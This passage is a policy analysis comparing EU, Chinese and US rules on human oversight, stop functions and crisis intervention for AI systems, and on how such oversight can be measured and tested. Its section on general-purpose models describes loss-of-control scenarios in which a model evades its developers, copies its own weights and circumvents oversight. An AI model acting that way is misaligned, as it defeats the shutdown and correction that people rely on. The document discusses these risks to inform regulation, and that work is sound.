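Because of the word "or", a provider could argue that users need only a way to intervene, not a way to stop the system completely. For example, a pump could let the patient lower the dose but not switch off automatic dosing. That argument seems weak for a device that can kill, since Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the risk. It is stronger where any halt would be dangerous, because Article 14(4) requires only what is proportionate.

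Only the people assigned to oversight need to have this power. A job applicant need not be given a way to stop the ranking tool, even if she is the first to notice that it rejects everyone over fifty. Article 14 sets no maximum time between pressing the stop button and reaching the safe state, although the standards bodies' drafts address reaction times and safe states. Under Article 9, the provider must test whether the system meets the Act's technical requirements, including those in Article 14, so it should try the stop function before selling the product. The employer has no express duty to hold a drill, so its staff might have to find and use the button for the first time in an emergency.

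Article 26(5) requires a deployer, such as an employer, to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that using the system according to its instructions may create an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The word "may" sets a fairly low threshold. For example, an employer that sees a tool give every applicant over fifty a score of zero does not have to prove discrimination before it stops using the tool.

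Article 26(5) has no equivalent of the safe-state requirement. A hospital that discovers a dosing fault must suspend use of the pumps, but the article does not require it to move the patients to another treatment first. The hospital should still have time to do so, because "without undue delay" applies to informing others and the suspension has no separate deadline. A court is also unlikely to expect the hospital to endanger its patients to comply a few minutes sooner.

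The duty also does not apply to many people who use insulin pumps. Under the Act, a person who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer, so a patient at home has no duty to suspend use of the pump. Her protection depends on the pump's design, her doctors and the manufacturer's duties under the AI Act and medical device law.

Permanent withdrawal is mainly a matter for providers and authorities. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Under Article 79, an authority can order similar steps within no more than 15 working days. A power to withdraw a product cannot replace a working stop function, because 15 working days may be quick for a recall but is far too slow for a patient whose pump is overdosing her.

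### When a companion service must step in

China's measures on human-like AI services address another kind of emergency, in which the user is in danger even though the software may be working as intended. Article 11 of the CAC's December 2025 draft set out a graded response. If a provider found that a user showed extreme emotions or addiction, it had to take necessary measures. If it saw signs of a threat to life, health or property, it had to send comforting messages, encourage the user to seek help and offer professional assistance. If a user explicitly spoke of carrying out suicide or self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation, and the provider had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

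The final text of April 2026 no longer requires a human to take over. Article 13, in City-Yuwa's translation, requires a provider that discovers such an emergency to intervene with necessary measures, such as providing assistance, and to promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. The duty now also covers users who have suffered, or are about to suffer, a major financial loss.

If a user told her AI companion that she had just swallowed a box of pills, the draft would have required an employee to take over the chat. Read literally, the final measures would let the provider comply without any employee seeing the conversation. The app could display an emergency number and automatically message the contact she named when she registered.

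There were good reasons to doubt the draft. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) called the takeover duty "striking and logistically complicated". A service with millions of users would need trained staff at all hours. The article also cited a warning by the legal scholar Jeremy Daum that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* expected the draft to be extremely difficult to turn into practical compliance measures.

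Removing the requirement was probably sensible, since an untrained employee could do real harm. But the CAC could have required providers to give users the option of speaking to a trained person. That would have kept a human available without forcing a stranger on the user, though it would still have been expensive.

The duty to contact someone may now matter more than the duty to intervene. 段 and colleagues describe contacting a guardian or emergency contact as a step to take when necessary, but the translated article contains no such condition, and Latham & Watkins also treats contact as part of the required response. The difference matters when, for example, a teenager's guardian is the cause of her distress. Under the final measures, all users are also asked for a guardian or emergency contact, whereas the draft required this information at registration only from minors and elderly users.

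The provider must act "promptly", but the articles set no limit in minutes. Its safety assessment must examine how the provider identifies extreme situations, responds to them and manages interventions. The draft had expressly included human takeovers in the assessment. Providers must carry out an assessment before launch and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Provincial authorities review the assessment reports every year. The articles do not require a provider to stage a mock crisis and time the response.

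Article 19 lets users stop the service themselves. They can leave by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword, and the service must stop promptly instead of trying to keep them talking. The draft gave this protection only to users of "emotional companionship" services. Article 19 is the most practical stop clause in the Chinese rules because it is clear who can use it and what should happen next.

The power to suspend the service changed more subtly. Under the draft, a provider that found a serious safety hazard involving a user had to restrict or end that user's access and report to the authorities. Article 24 of the final measures instead covers serious risks in the service itself. The provider must take steps such as restricting functions or suspending the service, and must keep records, but the article no longer requires a report. The draft rule could have cut off a lonely person in the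 middle of a crisis, which the change avoids. As with the insulin pump, a sudden halt can hurt someone who depends on the system, so Article 20 requires notice before a service closes, where possible.

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires less intervention. A companion chatbot may engage with users only if its operator maintains a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. No employee has to join the chat and the operator does not have to call a relative, so the user decides whether to contact the service.

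Operators must publish their protocols and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. Those figures will not include the crises the software missed, and the law does not require anyone to test the referral function. An injured user can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. Singer and Sheehan contrast this reliance on lawsuits with the CAC's supervision in China. Since November 2025, New York has imposed a similar duty to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services.

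*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛艳艳, 2026), a comparison based on the Chinese draft, describes the American approach as a procedural defence that leaves most choices to the user and intervenes only in extreme cases. It says China's approach also tries to protect users' wider social relationships. China's final measures still fit that description in many respects, but the two approaches now barely differ on human takeover, since both China and California let software give the first response. The main remaining difference is whether the company must alert someone the user knows.

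### Blocking agents and switching off government systems

China's Opinions on agents are less specific than its companion rules. Point 2 calls for tools that can detect, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's non-compliant behaviour. In Geopolitechs' translation, Point 10 calls for stronger "human-machine collaborative review, interception, and blocking capabilities" to prevent systemic risks.

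If the furniture company's agent has paid two forged invoices and is about to pay a third, interception could stop the third payment, and blocking the agent would stop any later ones. Neither would return the money already paid, which is presumably why the Opinions also mention recovery. The text does not specify whether the owner, the software company or the bank should be able to block the agent.

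It does not set a reaction time either. Payments can go through in seconds, so a person who reviews every alert would often be too late. A workable system would probably hold suspicious payments automatically and let a person release them. The Opinions encourage research on security testing and independent evaluation of agents, but do not require anyone to test this function. In sensitive sectors, regulators could also use product recalls to withdraw an agent.

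US federal agencies have firmer instructions under memorandum M-25-21, which requires them to ensure that high-impact AI has an appropriate fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, when this is practicable and consistent with existing agency practices. The fail-safe does not always need a human trigger. The memorandum gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately, where waiting for a person's approval would be impracticable. This is more realistic than requiring a manual trigger for every system, because an automatic brake, for example, could act too late if a supervisor had to confirm the obstacle first.

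Vought's memorandum also requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that is not performing at an appropriate level and keeping it out of use until they have brought it back into compliance. An agency that has to stop a non-compliant use must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". That wording suits the insulin pump better than Article 26(5) does, because a federal hospital could switch off the automated dosing and keep the pump running at a fixed rate, if that rate was safe for the patient.

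The memorandum makes the agency as a whole responsible for discontinuing the AI, and does not guarantee that a nurse at the bedside, for example, can trigger this. It also sets no limit on how long the agency may take once a problem appears. Agencies must test high-impact AI under conditions that reflect its expected real-world results, but the memorandum does not specifically require them to test the fail-safe or rehearse the shutdown.

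A chief AI officer may waive a practice only if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the practices where practicable. Staff know least about how new systems fail, so a pilot is a poor place to leave out a fail-safe, though the exemption is understandable because agencies have to try systems somewhere.

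### Loss of control over general-purpose models

A stop function depends on the system responding to the stop command. Rules for the most capable general-purpose models also cover cases where it does not. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a loss of control in which an AI evades its creators and acquires resources on its own to copy itself and gain power. Switching off one server would not help much if copies were already running elsewhere.

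The most detailed EU text is the safety and security part of the voluntary Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, it covers risk assessment, safety and security measures, and incident reporting for models with systemic risk. Signatories must always assess the risk that humans lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. They must evaluate the model and the effectiveness of their safeguards, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

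If a model's systemic risk is not acceptable, signatories to the Code must reduce it before proceeding, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. This goes beyond assessment, since a company can hardly do these things without retaining some power over the model. But the Code doesn't prescribe a shutdown mechanism or a deadline for using one. Its fixed deadlines are for reporting. For example, a signatory has five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems. The weights are the numerical values that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

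Article 55 of the AI Act still requires providers that do not sign to assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026 and can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the model runs only on the provider's servers, such a measure could take effect within hours. If the provider has published the weights, it cannot delete every copy that others have downloaded.

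California's Senate Bill 53 is binding but imposes no general duty to maintain the ability to shut a model down. Under the law, in force since January 2026, a model's escape from the control of its developer or user is a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks and respond to critical safety incidents. The framework must also address the risk of a model used inside the company circumventing oversight.

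If a developer promises in its framework to shut down a model that resists control, it must keep that promise or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that makes no such promise can still comply by describing other measures. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which may help the authorities respond but does not stop the model. Reports are due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

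California's legislature passed a stronger rule in Senate Bill 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. SB 53 kept disaster planning but dropped the shutdown requirement. This makes the law easier to comply with, but leaves the public more dependent on the shutdown controls each developer chooses to build.

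China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 comes closest to calling for a stop function, but it is soft law. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, and the national computer emergency response centre released it in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework suggests "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. An appendix calls for human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. "One-click" suggests that intervention should be easy, but it does not specify how quickly the system must stop.

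The Framework also grades AI risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The level depends on how a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. In China Daily (2025), the Shanghai researcher Wang Yingchun called the new focus on keeping technology under human control a "major leap" in governance logic. Wang may be right about the thinking behind the Framework, but it does not penalize developers for leaving out the circuit breaker.

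It could still have practical effects. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards only four months after the Framework's first version, and that some standards for labelling AI-generated content soon took effect. Emergency controls could follow the same route, although they are harder to standardise than labels because a method that safely stops a chatbot may be dangerous when used on a power station.

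Some people put more faith in limits that apply before anything goes wrong. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends managing the risk by restricting where developers deploy a system, what resources it can reach and what it is permitted to do. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts similarly think computing quotas, credit ceilings and access permissions make some catastrophic scenarios unrealistic. This confidence seems excessive if a capable model can find a way around the limits. For ordinary failures, though, a limit can work even if nobody notices the problem in time. If the furniture company's bank caps the agent's payments at RMB 50,000 a day, a fraudster cannot empty the account while the owner is asleep.

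## Whether the clauses can be measured

A bank can prove that it caps an agent's payments at RMB 50,000 a day by producing the list of transactions. An employer may have a training certificate and a log of clicks to support its claim that managers oversee a ranking tool, but neither is evidence of whether a manager would have noticed that applicant 140 was better than three people in the top ten.

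An inspector who checks an oversight duty needs to know what act to look for, how much of it is enough, how to test it, what record would prove it and who has to look at the record. The table gives the answers for the main clauses. "None" means the rule itself has no answer, although a court, regulator or technical standard could supply one.

| Clause | Observable act | Threshold | Test | Record | Who checks |
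|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU:** AI Act, Article 14(4)(a) to (d) | The overseer interprets an output and can reject or change it | "Appropriate and proportionate" | The provider chooses one | Technical documentation | The provider, for most Annex III systems; authorities afterwards |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The overseer intervenes or brings the system to a safe state | No time limit | The provider chooses one | Technical documentation | As above |
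| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people confirm a match | Two people; no accuracy level | The provider chooses one | Log entries for both checks | The provider or an outside assessment body; authorities afterwards |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | The deployer assigns a competent person with authority | "Necessary" competence, training and authority | None | Appointment and training records; system logs | Market surveillance authorities |
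| GDPR, Article 22 | A person considers the case and can change the result | "Meaningful" involvement, according to guidelines | None | The organisation's evidence of what its reviewers do | Data protection authorities and courts |
| **China:** Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | A person decides after someone refuses an automated decision | None | None | Impact assessment, kept for three years | The CAC and courts |
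| Ethics review measures | A committee considers whether users can control the system | Five members; 30 days | None for the finished controls | Application and decision | The developer's committee; outside experts for the riskiest projects |
| Human-like AI measures, Article 13 | The provider intervenes in a crisis and contacts someone | "Promptly" | Safety assessment | Assessment report | Provincial authorities |
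| Opinions on agents, point 6 | The user makes or authorises a decision | None | None | None | Nobody named |
| **US:** Memorandum M-25-21 | Staff can intervene; a fail-safe limits harm | "Appropriate" | General testing before use | Agency documents; published waivers | The agency itself |
| California privacy rules | A reviewer analyses the output and can change the decision | Knowledge, analysis and authority; no minimum time | None | The business's own evidence | The business, then the privacy agency |
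| Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators exercise judgment over the use of force | "Appropriate levels" | Realistic tests of the weapon | Test and approval records | Senior defence officials |

Most of these clauses describe an observable act, but their thresholds are mostly adjectives such as "appropriate" or counts of people and days. Few clauses include a specific test. The organisation bound by a clause is often also the first to check its own compliance.

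Article 9 of the AI Act offers a partial remedy by requiring providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. A provider could decide, for example, that test users must correct 60% of the errors it has planted in a sample, and would then have to meet that threshold. It could also pick an easy metric, such as whether every test user finds the override button within ten seconds. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) points out that the technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures. An authority that requests the file should at least be able to see what the provider chose to measure.

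### What the existing numbers count

The rules contain many numbers. Two people must confirm a face match, a Chinese ethics committee has 30 days, a platform must answer a driver within two weeks, and an employer must keep its logs for six months. These numbers describe procedure, and they are easy to check and hard to dispute. If a stadium's log shows that only one steward confirmed a match before the club turned a man away, the club has broken the rule, and this can be established without assessing the steward's thinking.

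But two stewards who confirm whatever the system proposes meet the required number just as well as two who compare the photos carefully. A platform can also meet its deadline by sending a driver a well-written refusal on the thirteenth day without reopening the case.

Testing whether oversight works requires measuring its effect on the outputs. The catch rate is the share of a system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate is the share of its right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. For a stop function, the useful measure is the time between the alarm and the safe state. None of the clauses in the table sets a limit for any of these. New York City's bias audits produce figures about outcomes, comparing how a hiring tool selects or scores different groups of applicants, but they do not cover what the manager does with the scores.

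The override rate, the share of outputs that the reviewer changes, is the easiest figure to collect. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), recommends in a non-binding guide to Article 14 that a system record both the action it proposed and the one the responsible person finally took, which is enough to calculate the rate.

The share of results that an official changes is hard to interpret. If she changes 50 out of 1,000, she may have corrected all 50 of the software's errors, or she may have changed 50 good results and left 50 bad ones alone. A rate of zero looks worse, but a careful reviewer would also change nothing if the software made no errors. An authority could reasonably treat zero changes in several thousand cases as a reason to visit the office, though not as proof of a breach.

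### How a harmonised standard would fill in Article 14

The AI Act leaves much of this detail to harmonised standards. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, following it creates a presumption of compliance. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that this presumption shifts the burden of evidence. A provider that follows the standard can point to a shared method instead of defending its own in detail. The provider must still comply with the Act, so an authority could act against a system that met the standard but left its users unable to intervene.

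Each harmonised standard has an annex that maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In a clause, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A hypothetical clause stating that overseers "shall correct at least half of the planted errors in a test of 400 cases" would supply an observable act, a threshold and a test, and the test report would be the record. If the clause said only that providers "should consider testing for automation bias", a provider could probably skip the test and keep the presumption of conformity.

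The relevant draft European standard is prEN 18229-3. Human oversight originally shared a draft with logging and transparency. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the working group reviewed the last requests for changes to the joint draft in January and then sent it to the Commission. By July, each subject had its own draft, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed all three as still under development. DIN, the German standards institute, published the English text of the oversight draft on 7 August and took public comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

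DIN sells the draft, and only the table of contents is free. It shows which subjects the drafters thought needed a clause, but not what any clause requires.

Several clause titles in the draft correspond to gaps in Article 14. The Act sets no time limit for stopping a system, and the draft has a clause called "Reaction timeframe". The clause could fix a number of seconds or tell each provider to work out a number for its own product, but the title doesn't show which. Another clause covers the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", which would matter for an insulin pump that adjusts the dose every few minutes while the patient is asleep. AESIA also uses an insulin pump as an example, but a doctor has to validate each dose before the patient receives it. This safeguard is sensible if the pump can wait for a doctor, but useless if it has to react in the middle of the night.

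The clause on "overload and conflict" may be of limited help to a hiring manager with seven lists to review on a Friday, because the draft is primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*. But another clause covers measures that the provider specifies and the deployer carries out, which could include a limit on applications per hour.

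The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. A recruiter who rereads a sample of last week's rejections is reviewing retrospectively. A manager who steps in when the ranking tool pauses and calls her because everyone over fifty has scored zero is responding to an alert. A nurse who watches a patient's readings throughout a shift is monitoring continuously. Each would need a different test to be useful. The recruiter's test would use a sample with known errors, the manager's would set off an alarm at an inconvenient moment, and the nurse's would last long enough for her attention to drop.

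One clause on automation bias covers awareness and another covers testing. Laux and Ruschemeier worried that providers would treat the Act's wording as a duty to display a notice, so the separate testing clause is encouraging. But in DIN's contents list, both clauses and the next one start on the same page, so the testing clause can hardly contain a detailed protocol, although it could refer to one elsewhere.

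For face matches, the draft has clauses on "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" and "manual reviewer independence mechanisms". The independence mechanisms might keep the second steward from seeing the first one's decision, which Article 14(5) does not do.

The outcome of the enquiry does not seem to be public yet. If it was positive, the standard may move quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure under which the European standards bodies skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and deal with the comments in the next version. Even if a national committee complained in October that the testing clause had no pass mark, the first edition could still come out without one.

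The standard on quality management gives a rough idea of the timing. ETUC reports that the draft failed its enquiry in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. If the oversight draft took as long from the end of its enquiry, providers could rely on it from about June 2027, roughly five months before the duties for Annex III systems start. It could easily take longer, since agreeing on how a company should manage quality is probably easier than agreeing on how to test a person's judgement.

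An international standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in preparation. ISO/IEC (2025) describes it as guidance on human control and monitoring for all types of organisation throughout a system's life cycle, so it is also meant for employers that only buy a ranking tool. A twelve-week ballot on the draft began in November 2025, and Portail Qualité still listed the standard as under development in July 2026. Because it is guidance, a company cannot really fail it. Following it also would not give a European provider the presumption of compliance unless the EU cited it as a harmonised standard.

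### Checklists and experiments

The people who write these standards must decide what counts as evidence of effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to experiments on the overseers.

A checklist turns Article 14 of the EU AI Act into items an auditor can tick off. Examples include whether someone has told the overseer about the tendency to trust AI too much, whether she has had adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. Auditors already check other software this way, and a small company can afford it.

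However, the hiring manager's employer could tick all of these items in an afternoon without changing how she reviews a list. Adding more items would not necessarily solve this. Langer and colleagues point out that one could add requirements indefinitely, for instance on the overseer's skills or on how long she may work without a break. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the audit, or whether evidence that oversight has failed should trigger a new one.

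In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed wrong outputs, stepped in when necessary and corrected bad decisions. A provider could also compare designs, for example by giving half of the participants an explanation of each score and the other half only the score. This produces actual evidence and can show how to improve the oversight.

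Such studies are expensive, however. Langer and colleagues note that someone trained in psychology or a similar field has to plan the study and interpret the results, and that one study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion. The results may not apply to another workplace. A software update or a new team could make them out of date, and there is no obvious rule for when to repeat the study.

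Both methods are limited by the lack of an agreed right answer, as in Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example. Psychological terms such as "understanding" are also hard to define in a way an auditor can measure. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible, while a small business may avoid AI because it cannot tell whether it would comply.

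One of their suggestions is to combine the methods by running an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. But a checklist usually does give a clear result. It shows whether the manager has had the training, and if she has, nothing would trigger the experiment. The severity of the possible harm would be a better trigger, perhaps together with warning signs such as an override rate of zero.

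Dividing the work between the two companies would also make sense. The provider of the ranking tool could run one good experiment and spread the cost over all its customers. If the instructions for use then set the tested pace as a limit, an auditor could use a checklist and a clock to see whether an employer stays within it. Few providers would volunteer such a limit, so a standard would probably have to require it.

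AESIA's guide describes an easier experiment. The provider builds a "forced error" mode into the system, which deliberately generates some wrong outputs. The employer or hospital turns it on before the system goes live, or later as a training exercise, and analyses how its staff respond. In the guide's medical example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to spot the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. In another example, an official has to notice that a proposed amount of aid does not fit a family's income and needs.

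AESIA restricts the mode to test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real one. But staff in a test environment may well know they are being tested, and most people read more carefully when they expect a trick. Airport security avoids this problem with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into the X-rays of real bags. The software tells the screener that the weapon was fictional as soon as she responds, so nobody detains a passenger by mistake. A benefits office could do the same with invented families, provided that the software removed them before the office paid any money.

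The guide sets no pass mark, so an employer whose staff miss every planted error has still followed the recommendation.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

A pass mark is harder to choose than it looks, because reviewers also make mistakes of their own. Suppose a benefits office uses software to calculate N awards. The software gets a share e of them wrong. The official who reviews them has a catch rate c and a false override rate f, and whenever she catches a wrong award she replaces it with the right one. After her review, the number of wrong awards is:

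N·e·(1−c) + N·(1−e)·f

N·e·(1−c) counts the wrong awards that she misses, and N·(1−e)·f counts the right ones that she spoils.

With 1,000 awards and an error rate of 5%, the software makes 50 errors. If the official catches 30% of them, she corrects 15 and misses 35. If she also wrongly changes 2% of the 950 correct awards, she adds 19 new errors. The office ends up with 54 wrong awards, four more than it would have had without her review.

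Review corrects as many errors as it introduces when c = f·(1−e)/e. In this example, that is 0.02 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 38%. This threshold depends heavily on the software's error rate, as the next table shows for the same false override rate of 2%.

| Software error rate | Errors in 1,000 awards before review | Correct awards spoiled by the official | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
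| 20% | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| 5% | 50 | 19 | 38% |
| 1% | 10 | about 20 | Impossible |

With very accurate software, even an official who caught every error would increase the number of wrong awards, because she would correct ten and wrongly change about twenty that were right. Setting one minimum catch rate for all systems would therefore be a mistake. A rate of 50% would be more than enough for poor software, but useless for very good software unless the official also had a very low false override rate.

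These rates are invented for the example. Catch rates measured in experiments vary with the task. An office could measure its own with a seeded-error test, which inserts known wrong outputs and counts how many the reviewer corrects. Suppose it prepares 1,200 cases, 60 of them with errors to match the error rate in normal work, and the official catches 18.

The official's catch rate in the test is 30%, below the 38% she needs, but the 1,200 cases she reviewed included only 60 errors, too few to show whether her review helps. Under the usual normal approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 42%. At 18%, her review would increase errors from 50 to about 60, and at 42% it would reduce them to about 48.

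A larger test could settle it. If she caught 39 of 130 errors, which is also 30%, the upper end of the interval would fall just below 38%. But with errors in 5% of cases, a test with 130 errors needs 2,600 cases. The office could save time by planting an error in every third case, but an official who keeps finding errors will probably look harder than she normally does.

The false override rate is uncertain as well. If the official wrongly changed 23 of the 1,140 correct awards in the smaller test, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 2.8%, which would put the catch rate she needs between about 23% and 53%. An office that measured only how many errors its staff caught could get the answer wrong even with a very large sample. All of these intervals also assume that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones and that one mistake does not make the next more likely,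 and neither assumption is certain.

Counting errors has a more basic weakness, because it treats every error as equally bad. If the 15 errors the official corrected would have left families without rent money, and the 19 she added are overpayments of a few euros, she has done a good job even though the total rose from 50 to 54. The count also leaves out reasons for review that have little to do with accuracy, such as giving a family the chance to explain its situation to a person.

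A standard would therefore do better to require evidence that review reduces expected harm than to set a catch rate. The provider would have to measure the software's error rate and both of the reviewer's rates, report the uncertainty in each, and explain how it weighed different errors. An authority could then dispute specific weights.

### Why driving rules can set limits in seconds

Rules for automated driving show that lawmakers can set numerical requirements for human intervention. UN Regulation 157 allows systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver having to steer, at speeds of up to 130 km/h. When such a system needs the driver to take over, it must issue a demand and make it more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop safely, but it must normally wait at least ten seconds after the start of the demand before doing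 so.

Before any takeover demand, the regulation also requires the system to treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two indicators, such as eye movements or use of the controls, have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If the driver seems unavailable, the car gives a warning and must demand a takeover no more than 15 seconds later.

China took a similar approach in a draft mandatory standard for driver-assistance systems, published in September 2025. The person is still driving when these systems are on, so the draft limits how long a system can wait before warning drivers who take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road.

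Such numbers are possible because the task is narrow and the car's speed limits the time available. A car at 130 km/h travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, and engineers can work out what it might meet in that distance. The required action, taking control of the car, is also clear. An independent laboratory can put a driver in a car on a test track, trigger the demand and read the result from the car's data. The task also varies little between cars, so a single figure can apply to the whole industry.

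Hiring has no comparable deadline. Four minutes may be enough to review 200 applications if 190 of the applicants lack a licence the job legally requires, and far too little if all 200 are qualified. A legislator could set a minimum of two minutes per application, but a manager can leave a CV open on the screen without reading it. Even if she reads it, two experienced recruiters might disagree about whether she chose correctly.

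A bank can see some of its lending errors after a few years, when borrowers fail to repay. But it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't count the good applicants its loan officers should have approved despite a low score. Langer and colleagues also note that someone who watches a vehicle may have to stay alert for a long time, whereas someone who oversees hiring or credit decisions may need training in ethical reasoning, which is harder to measure.

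Bisconti and Galisai argue that a standard for all sectors can require oversight and describe how to test it, but cannot set performance thresholds that make sense everywhere. A miss rate that is acceptable for a tool that detects harmful posts would be unacceptable for one that detects tumours. They propose sector profiles that add specific limits to the general methods. A profile for hiring could set a maximum number of applications reviewed per hour and provide test files on which a panel of recruiters had agreed in advance. It would not cover close cases on which recruiters disagree, but it would detect a manager who approves a list without reading it.

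The driving numbers also have limits. A driver who takes the wheel after six seconds has met the deadline but may still not know why the car requested it. The rule protects passengers by also requiring a fallback for a driver who never responds. That requirement would be easy to copy. A ranking tool could hold every rejection until a person has opened the application and recorded a reason, and keep the applicant under consideration if nobody did so by the deadline.

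## What experiments show about people who check AI

Requiring a person to open each application before it is rejected helps only if that person notices when the AI's score is wrong. Researchers have tested this kind of checking with doctors, recruiters, bank staff and programmers, and the results vary widely. In some experiments, people followed the AI's wrong advice and made mistakes they would have avoided on their own, while in others they ignored correct advice that would have improved their decisions.

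### How researchers measure reliance on AI

Researchers measure automation bias by giving people cases with known answers and varying the advice. Suppose 90 radiologists read the same scans, 30 without advice, 30 with correct advice and 30 with wrong advice. If the radiologists without advice get 80% of the scans right and those with wrong advice get 50%, the wrong advice lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points. Without the no-advice group, nobody could tell whether the errors came from the advice or from the difficulty of the scans.

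In other studies, people answer alone, then see the AI's advice and can change their answer. Researchers measure how often people who were wrong adopt correct advice, and how often people who were right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. An ideal overseer would score 100% on both measures. Someone who copies every recommendation scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignores them all scores the reverse.

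*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause in clinical work. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a nurse overlooks a patient's falling blood pressure because the monitor sounded no alarm. A commission error is following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when a nurse gives a dose that the software wrongly recommends although the patient's chart lists an allergy to the drug.

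The difference matters for the law because an override button can prevent only the mistakes that somebody notices. The nurse with the chart could question the recommendation she sees, but when the monitor stays silent, she has nothing to override. She can also make the opposite mistake, called under-reliance, and dismiss a correct alarm.

Much of the early research came from aviation. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and explained over-reliance as a problem of how people divide their attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their finding that people are especially likely to skip their own checks under a heavy mental load. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that both experts and beginners were susceptible to over-reliance, and that training and instructions did not prevent it.

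Wrong AI suggestions can sharply reduce the accuracy of even experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, published in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Experience also helped in a smaller radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where wrong feedback cut accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

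### Doctors and programmers who work with language models

Advice from language models comes with fluent explanations, which might make a mistake harder to spot than a wrong category on a mammogram. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

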